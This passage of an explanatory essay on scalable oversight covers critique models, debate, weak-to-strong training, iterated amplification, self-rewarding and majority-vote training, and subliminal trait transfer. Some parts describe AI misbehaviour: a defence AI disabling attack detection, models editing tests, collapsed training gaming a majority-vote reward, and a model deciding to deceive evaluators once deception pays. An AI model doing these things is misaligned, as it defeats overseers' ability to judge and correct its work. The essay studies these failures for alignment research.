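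Without this information, the evaluator faces a difficult choice. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual design for a particle accelerator, and no physicist can follow its explanation. An evaluator that rejects everything it doesn't understand loses any useful designs that only the AI can understand. But if it rewards whatever seems to work, it may also reward hidden failures. For example, an AI that protects a computer network might earn a high score by disabling the system that detects attacks.

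People run a similar risk when they use methods they don't understand because those methods have worked before. A network engineer could accidentally choose a setting that stops the alarms without stopping the attacks. Training is much more likely to find such a mistake and repeat it, because it searches through a huge number of actions and reinforces the ones that look good. But a person who tried many settings and kept whatever silenced the alarms would run the same risk as training.

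Reading the model's reasoning might not be enough either. Training can reinforce a habit that earns undeserved high scores, such as editing tests, without the model ever thinking about deceiving anyone. An evaluator who searched the reasoning for a plan to deceive would then find none.

Leike (2024) argues more optimistically in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, and a monitor uses its full ability, the monitor should catch an agent of similar size behaving badly. As the copied painting shows, this argument fails when the evidence of bad behaviour isn't in what the monitor sees, however capable the monitor is.

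### Critiques, debate and answers that are easier to check

A bug in a program can be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. A critic model can therefore help an evaluator who isn't a better programmer than the model being evaluated. In a talk in July 2024, Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which people added bugs to code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model to point out flaws.

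The critic missed fewer bugs than before, an improvement Leike estimated was equivalent to using about 30 times as much computation in pretraining. But it was tested on the same kind of inserted bugs it had trained on. In a harder test, people had to decide whether programs written by a model were correct, without running them. Those helped by the critic did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Leike expected a stronger model to give clearer results, since these experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation.

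In debate, a related method, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. Each copy can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge can concentrate on the disputed points instead of checking everything. This could help a judge who can follow an argument but couldn't have produced it. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood, and on at least one copy being able to see the relevant mistake. Two copies of the same model may both miss it.

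OpenAI also tried training a model to write answers that are easier to check. It trained an "honest" model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small verifier, and a "sneaky" model to convince the same verifier of wrong solutions. The verifier was trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Unlike debaters, the honest and sneaky models never responded to each other, and each kept the same role.

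The researchers trained the models to convince a small verifier, and encouragingly, the benefit carried over to people. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became better at judging the solutions and needed less time. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the honest model solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting the model think freely and then write a separate explanation for the evaluator, but the researchers had not tried this.

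### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

People may eventually have to judge work beyond their own ability. To study whether models would then learn the evaluators' intentions or their mistakes, researchers at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human evaluator. They trained it on half of a dataset with correct labels and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model on those labels and compared it with an equally large model trained on correct labels.

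The larger model can do better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose the small model mislabels 30% of restaurant reviews at random. The larger model can't predict which labels are wrong, so it will probably learn the correct pattern. But if the small model mislabels every sarcastic review, the larger model can learn to make the same mistake.

Leike reported that the larger model outperformed its teacher on a range of language tasks, even when their pretraining computation differed by a factor of about 10,000, though it was less accurate than a model trained on correct labels. On reward modelling, it did little better than its teacher. This result is less encouraging for human feedback, because reward modelling is the task closest to what human evaluators do. Leike considered this result some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't be enough for much stronger models,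 but acknowledged that people differ from small models and may make different mistakes.

### Testing an evaluator when nobody knows the right answer

To find out whether an evaluator will help or do harm, a developer has to estimate q. This is simple in school mathematics, where the right answers are known, but much harder for a research proposal. The developer can hire better experts, if any are available, and compare their judgements with the evaluator's.

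Leike proposed planting flaws instead. A developer deliberately worsens an answer, for example by adding a bug or removing an essential step. The changed version is then very likely to be worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. The share of pairs in which a judge prefers the original is an estimate of q. If a judge prefers the original in 140 of 200 pairs, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%.

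The estimate is useful only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. A judge might notice a clumsy edit but miss a mistake that the model treats as correct. Similarly, GPT 5.4's success at rejecting altered basketball scores doesn't show that it would reject its own wrong answers. Leike therefore also suggested training models to introduce flaws that are as serious and as hard to notice as possible.

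Developers would also have to repeat the test during training, because a judge can become less reliable as the model changes, as happened in the medical rubric experiments. They would have to plant the flaws in the current model's answers each time, since a test that used only the original model's answers would miss this decline.

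## Do many small improvements add up to a smarter system?

A judge that is right 70% of the time can raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 69.6% by choosing between pairs of its answers. If a developer then trains the model until its single answers are as accurate as the chosen ones, the next round starts at 69.6% and the judge can raise the accuracy again. Some researchers hope that enough rounds could produce a system that is far more capable than the people who started the process and still does what they intended.

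### Evaluators that grow with the model

Paul Christiano proposed a version of this idea in December 2014. He described an AI called Arthur that takes whichever action a person called Hugh would rate most highly, which Christiano calls approval-directed behaviour. This works best if Hugh is very smart. He may not be, but he can take his time, and Christiano argued that a weak agent that thinks for long enough can oversee a slightly smarter one.

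Hugh can also ask Arthur for help with a rating. Arthur's advice is an action that Hugh can rate too, so as Arthur learns, the two of them together become better at evaluating, and Arthur then learns from better ratings. Hugh only needs to rate a random sample of actions, because a model learns to predict how he would rate the rest.

A later version, iterated distillation and amplification, has clearer steps:

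1. A person trains a model, A₀, to do a task about as well as the person can, for example by imitation.
2. The person takes on harder tasks by splitting them into parts and giving the parts to many copies of A₀. This is amplification. The team is slower and more expensive than one copy, but it makes better decisions.
3. A developer trains a new model, A₁, to reproduce the team's decisions quickly and without help. This is distillation.
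4. The person now works with copies of A₁, and the stronger team trains A₂. The loop then repeats.

Suppose each team has one person and two copies of the latest model. If A₀ imitates one person perfectly, A₁ imitates a group of three, A₂ a group of seven, and A₉ a group of 1,023. Whether the large group is much smarter than one person depends on whether people can split hard problems into parts that assistants can solve. The proposal assumes that at least some people can do this for any problem, given enough time, memory and help.

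How A₁ learns from the team also matters. If it copies the team's decisions, it has little chance to learn anything the team wouldn't do. If the team scores A₁'s own attempts instead, A₁ can find better answers than the team would have written, but it can also find answers that the team overrates.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version based on scores. To train a model to write fantasy novels, a person would have to read and judge whole novels. Other models could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing the characters. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so the person could train the helpers first. But the helpers have to cover everything that matters. If none checks whether the plot is original, training might produce well-written copies of existing books.

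### The same judge for four rounds

To see what repetition does, we can apply the formula for one round again and again:

p ← p + 2p(1 − p)(q − 0.5)

Here p is the model's accuracy and q is how often the judge picks the right answer when exactly one of two is right. We assume that each new model exactly matches the answers chosen in the previous round and that q never changes. Suppose q is 0.7 on four fifths of the questions, but on the other fifth the judge has a systematic bias and q is only 0.3:

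| Rounds completed | Accuracy where q = 0.7 | Accuracy where q = 0.3 | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 69.6% | 50.4% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 40.4% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 30.8% | 74.1% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 22.2% | 76.5% |

A developer who looks only at the last column sees steady progress and misses that, on a fifth of the questions, the model has gone from being right more than half the time to being wrong nearly four times out of five. With more rounds, overall accuracy approaches 80% as the model moves toward always being right on the other four fifths of the questions and always being wrong on this fifth.

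These errors also take time to undo. If the developer discovers the bias after four rounds and raises q to 0.7 on those questions too, the model needs five more rounds to get back above 60%. The longer the developer waits, the less often the model produces a right answer for the judge to choose.

### Programs that play against themselves

Board games provide the best-known case of improvements adding up. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the network to look many moves ahead and find better ones. Training then taught the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. With the improved network, the search found still better moves. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion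 Lee Sedol.

The search amplified the network, and training distilled the result back into it. The rules of Go determine who won every game, however strong the players are, but most of the work people want from a language model has no such rules for judging success.

### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the model itself as the judge. They first fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on human-written answers and on examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each one a score out of 5. The researchers paired the best-scoring answer with the worst and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They did this twice, which gave three versions of the model:

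| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Length of answers (version 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training on its own scores) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model became slightly better at judging, although it got no new examples of judging after the start. However, its answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which decided the contests, may have favoured them partly for that reason. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and again found that the later versions did better. But accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

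Later studies tried similar training with smaller Llama 3 models and adjusted the win rates for answer length. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), ordinary self-rewarding raised the win rate from 22.9% to 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5% over four rounds, so the last round added only 0.6 points. When the model also trained on comparisons of its own judgements, the fourth round added four points and the win rate reached 39.4%. This suggests that the model's ability to judge answers had limited its improvement.

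*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. The score of a Llama 3 model that judged its own answers rose from 20.3% to 21.8% in the second round, then fell to 16.9% in the third. The researchers used the same prompts in every round and suspect that new ones would have helped.

### Training on majority votes

For questions with short answers, a model can score its own answers without judging them. It answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The most common answer is right more often than a single answer, so it can substitute for the answer key.

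In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this with a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well on separate test problems as a model trained with the right answers. On the third, its accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, though at its peak it had reached about 75% of the final performance of ordinary training.

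The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree. It wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another case, in which a model with 3 billion parameters, after 846 training steps, correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave its final answer as 0. On another problem, it worked out the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the sampled answers to each problem agreed, so each received the full reward.

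A model in this state has no way back through the scores, because identical rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

Even before such a collapse, voting can reinforce mistakes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority reward, the probability of the most likely answer to a question converges to 1 whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time, training makes the right answer nearly certain. If the right answer instead starts at 35% and the first wrong one at 40%, training makes that wrong answer nearly certain, even though the model started out almost as accurate.

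But wrong votes on some questions don't necessarily spoil the whole update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the harm depends on whether the errors across a batch of questions have a common component. If the model makes unrelated slips on different questions, their effects on the parameters may largely cancel, but if every wrong vote is for 0, the effects add up. According to the same paper, researchers still haven't settled when training without labels works. Shafayat and colleagues suggest testing the model regularly on a few problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy starts to fall.

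### Problems that the model invents

Zhao and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025) kept an outside check on the answers but had the model write the problems. In one type of task, the model proposed a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter ran the program to find the correct output. The model then had to predict this output. In other tasks, it had to find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted several examples.

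The model also earned rewards for setting useful problems. The reward was zero if the model always or never solved the problem, and 1 minus its success rate otherwise. For example, a problem it solved a quarter of the time earned it 0.75. This encouraged the model to set problems it could solve only sometimes, so the problems could become harder as it improved.

The researchers used no human-written problems in this training, but their best 7-billion-parameter model did better overall on mathematics and programming tests than similar models trained on thousands of them. The interpreter prevents the kind of collapse seen with majority votes, because a wrong output gets no reward even if most of the model's answers agree on it. But it can only check problems that people can state as programs.

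### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If training on scores only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, repeated rounds will eventually run out of improvements to make. Researchers usually examine this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve them at all.

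Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

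With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, the base model had written at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that the base models were already capable of the reasoning the trained models used. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

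Liu and colleagues disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep training stable, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the frozen reference model with a more recent version. The trained model did better on a range of pass@k tests and solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest.

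These results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different models and training methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason ordinary training may stall. If every sampled answer to a problem fails, that problem contributes nothing to the update, and these are the problems that would extend the model's abilities the most.

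To get around this, Cai and colleagues gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 10 problems that it could barely solve and 10 that it hadn't solved in 256 attempts. They then continued reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can do, but some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, not from the scores.

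Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular choices that account for the improvement. They compared a base model with 4 billion parameters to a version trained with GRPO, using 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At each token, they checked whether the two models had the same first choice. If so, they sampled from the base model. If not, they used the trained model's choice, which happened at only about 4% of tokens. They also tried several smaller changes:

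| How the answer was produced | Correct in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, with the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the improvement. But most of the rest depended on choices the base model would not normally have made. Power sampling, which favours whole answers that already have a high probability under the base model, didn't produce the same gains on these problems, and neither did fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait".

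The mixed method also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so accuracy can improve with less loss of variety. The method isn't practical for everyday use because both models have to process every token. The result partly supports both sides, since the base model could write 96% of a successful answer, but training supplied decisions in the other 4% that simple sharpening did not.

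The difference between reliability and new ability also depends on the length of the task. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will finish about one attempt in a million, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of attempts. The model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it has gained the ability to do the whole task.

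### Do separately trained skills combine?

This example assumes that a model can combine the steps it has learned. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this by training a model on pairs of mathematical skills and then setting problems that needed both. The model did well on the individual skills, often scoring above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to the combined problems. On problems that called for a different kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

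*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results in programming. After reinforcement learning, a model could combine skills to write simulations of bouncing objects that it had almost never written correctly before. The paper suggests that skills are easier to combine in programming because a program can join existing modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea. The model's success rate remained near zero on simulations with qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly repeating paths.

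*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the number puzzle Countdown, drawing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Training helped the model solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, using tree shapes it hadn't seen. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, so success depended on how the calculations fitted together as well as how many there were.

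Practice at combining skills seems to help. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments with data structures that training on isolated skills isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. A developer who wants a more capable system therefore has to train it on larger tasks as well as on individual skills.

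### Staying ahead of the model

A system can gain ability in every round and still move away from what its trainers intended. Christiano's proposal depends on the evaluator being more capable, at every step, than the model being trained. Otherwise, the model may produce work with faults the evaluator can't recognise. In the later version of the proposal, the person and many copies of the current model have to understand the next model well enough to train it.

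The process also has to preserve the intended behaviour. Well-behaved models must still behave well as a team, and the new model must not pick up other aims while learning to reproduce the team's work. If the first model behaves as intended and both conditions hold in every round, the last model will also behave as intended. Leike and colleagues compare this reasoning to mathematical induction, but leave open whether a small mistake in one model leads to larger mistakes in the next.

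A simple formula shows why this matters so much. Let e be the share of situations in which the model behaves in an unintended way, and suppose that each round changes it to

e ← r·e + 0.01

Each round multiplies the existing faults by r and adds new faults in 1% of situations. If r is 0.5, each evaluator repairs half of the existing faults, and e never exceeds 2%. If r is 1, the faults add up to 10% after ten rounds. If r is 1.2, because a faulty evaluator produces further faults, they reach 26% after ten rounds. The number of rounds matters much less than whether r is above or below 1.

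### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects small faults to survive or grow. He expects training for a behaviour to produce something that mostly conforms to it but has odd exceptions, which he calls "weird squiggles". He thinks Christiano reasons as if training simply produces the intended behaviour. Image classifiers have similar faults, and people who search for them can find pictures that look ordinary to humans but that the classifier mislabels. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful system would keep putting itself in unusual situations, where such faults are most likely to matter, and that more computing power wouldn't remove them.

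Yudkowsky also doubts that the process can get started safely. He doesn't think a person with an IQ of 100 could build a trustworthy mind with an IQ of 140, even with a thousand years to work on it. So the first model that could safely train better ones would already have to be very smart, and ordinary gradient descent would have to produce it. He is also suspicious of the recursion itself, which he compares to trying to build an aeroplane by combining birds into larger and larger platforms instead of understanding aerodynamics.

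Christiano replies that the model needs to avoid failures that nobody could recover from, and developers can leave a wide margin around those, so it doesn't have to match the intended behaviour exactly. He agrees that a model may fail in situations unlike its training, but says developers can keep training it on the unusual situations it encounters. They can also practise on smaller systems, so the method doesn't have to work the first time. He thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods would scale up without much extra work, and he read Yudkowsky as giving more than a 90% chance that they wouldn't.

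A commenter found a gap in the argument by induction. A team can perform well on average and still miss the faults of the one model it has just trained. In response, Christiano proposes making fault-finding a large part of the team's own training, perhaps half. The team would search repeatedly for inputs that make the current model misbehave, so failing to find them would mean failing at one of its main tasks. He accepts that the plan fails if nobody can train a system to do this. Another commenter noted that many small errors can do serious damage if copies of a model all make them at once, and copies tend to have the same blind spots.

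Both men in effect treat r as uncertain and disagree about which value is more likely. In the medical rubric experiments, a judge accepted more and more bad answers as training continued, which shows that a fixed evaluator can fall behind the model it scores. The experiments don't test Christiano's proposal, in which the evaluator also improves.

### Could gradient descent skip the clumsy stage?

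A commenter on Cotra's essay offered a more hopeful argument. Gradient descent changes a model only slightly with each update, and the model's abilities usually change gradually too. A model that deceives its evaluators badly should therefore appear before one that deceives them skilfully. If the evaluators catch the clumsy deception and give it low scores, training will move the model away from deception before it becomes skilful.

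The commenter acknowledges that this takes deliberate work, such as tests that tempt the model to cheat or surprise checks by better evaluators. One reply points out that a continuous change can still be very steep. A model with a memory could also learn a lot between updates.

Another reply is that a model can become able to deceive before it decides to. Suppose honest work gets an average reward of 0.6, successful deception gets 1, and failed deception gets −1. If the chance of success is c, deception gets c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1 on average, which beats honest work only if c is above 0.8. A model that plans for reward would not deceive anyone at c = 0.5. But honest tasks could teach it about psychology and persuasion until c reached 0.85. It might then start to deceive its evaluators quite skilfully, without first going through a clumsy stage that they could punish.

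This reply depends on the model already trying to get reward. If it isn't, better persuasion skills alone don't give it a reason to deceive. The person who made the reply also suggested checking a model's written reasoning or internal activations for the earlier stage, in which it considers deception and rejects it as too risky.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In amplification and distillation, one model's outputs become the next model's training data, so developers might check these outputs to stop faults from spreading. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that checking may not be enough. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything other than plain numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.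 The researchers transferred harmful tendencies in a similar way, even after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain why with a theorem about a single small step of gradient descent. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. For a given input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in each parameter. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, using squared error as the loss, its parameters change by

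Δ_S ≈ α Jᵀ J Δ_T

where α is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ α ‖JΔ_T‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the input is about. Suppose J is (3, −1) and the teacher's two parameters changed by 0.02 and 0.01. The outputs then differ by 0.05. With α = 0.1, the student's parameters change by 0.015 and −0.005. The second parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is still positive, at 0.00025. If a gradient step made the teacher fond of owls, a student that imitates the teacher's numbers will, to a first approximation, also move towards liking owls, or at least not away from it.

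The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't determine how large the effect will be. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as little more than a random network that turns a bias into a slight statistical pattern in the numbers. Only a student with much the same internal structure can turn the pattern back into the bias. The paper suggests that this randomness may explain why biases for some animals transfer much better than others.

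The effect occurs when models start from the same pretrained parameters, as successive versions of a model often do. It can pass on intended behaviour as well as faults, because the mathematics is the same for both. A developer could prevent this by training each new model from a different starting point, but would then have to teach it every intended trait through the visible content of the examples.
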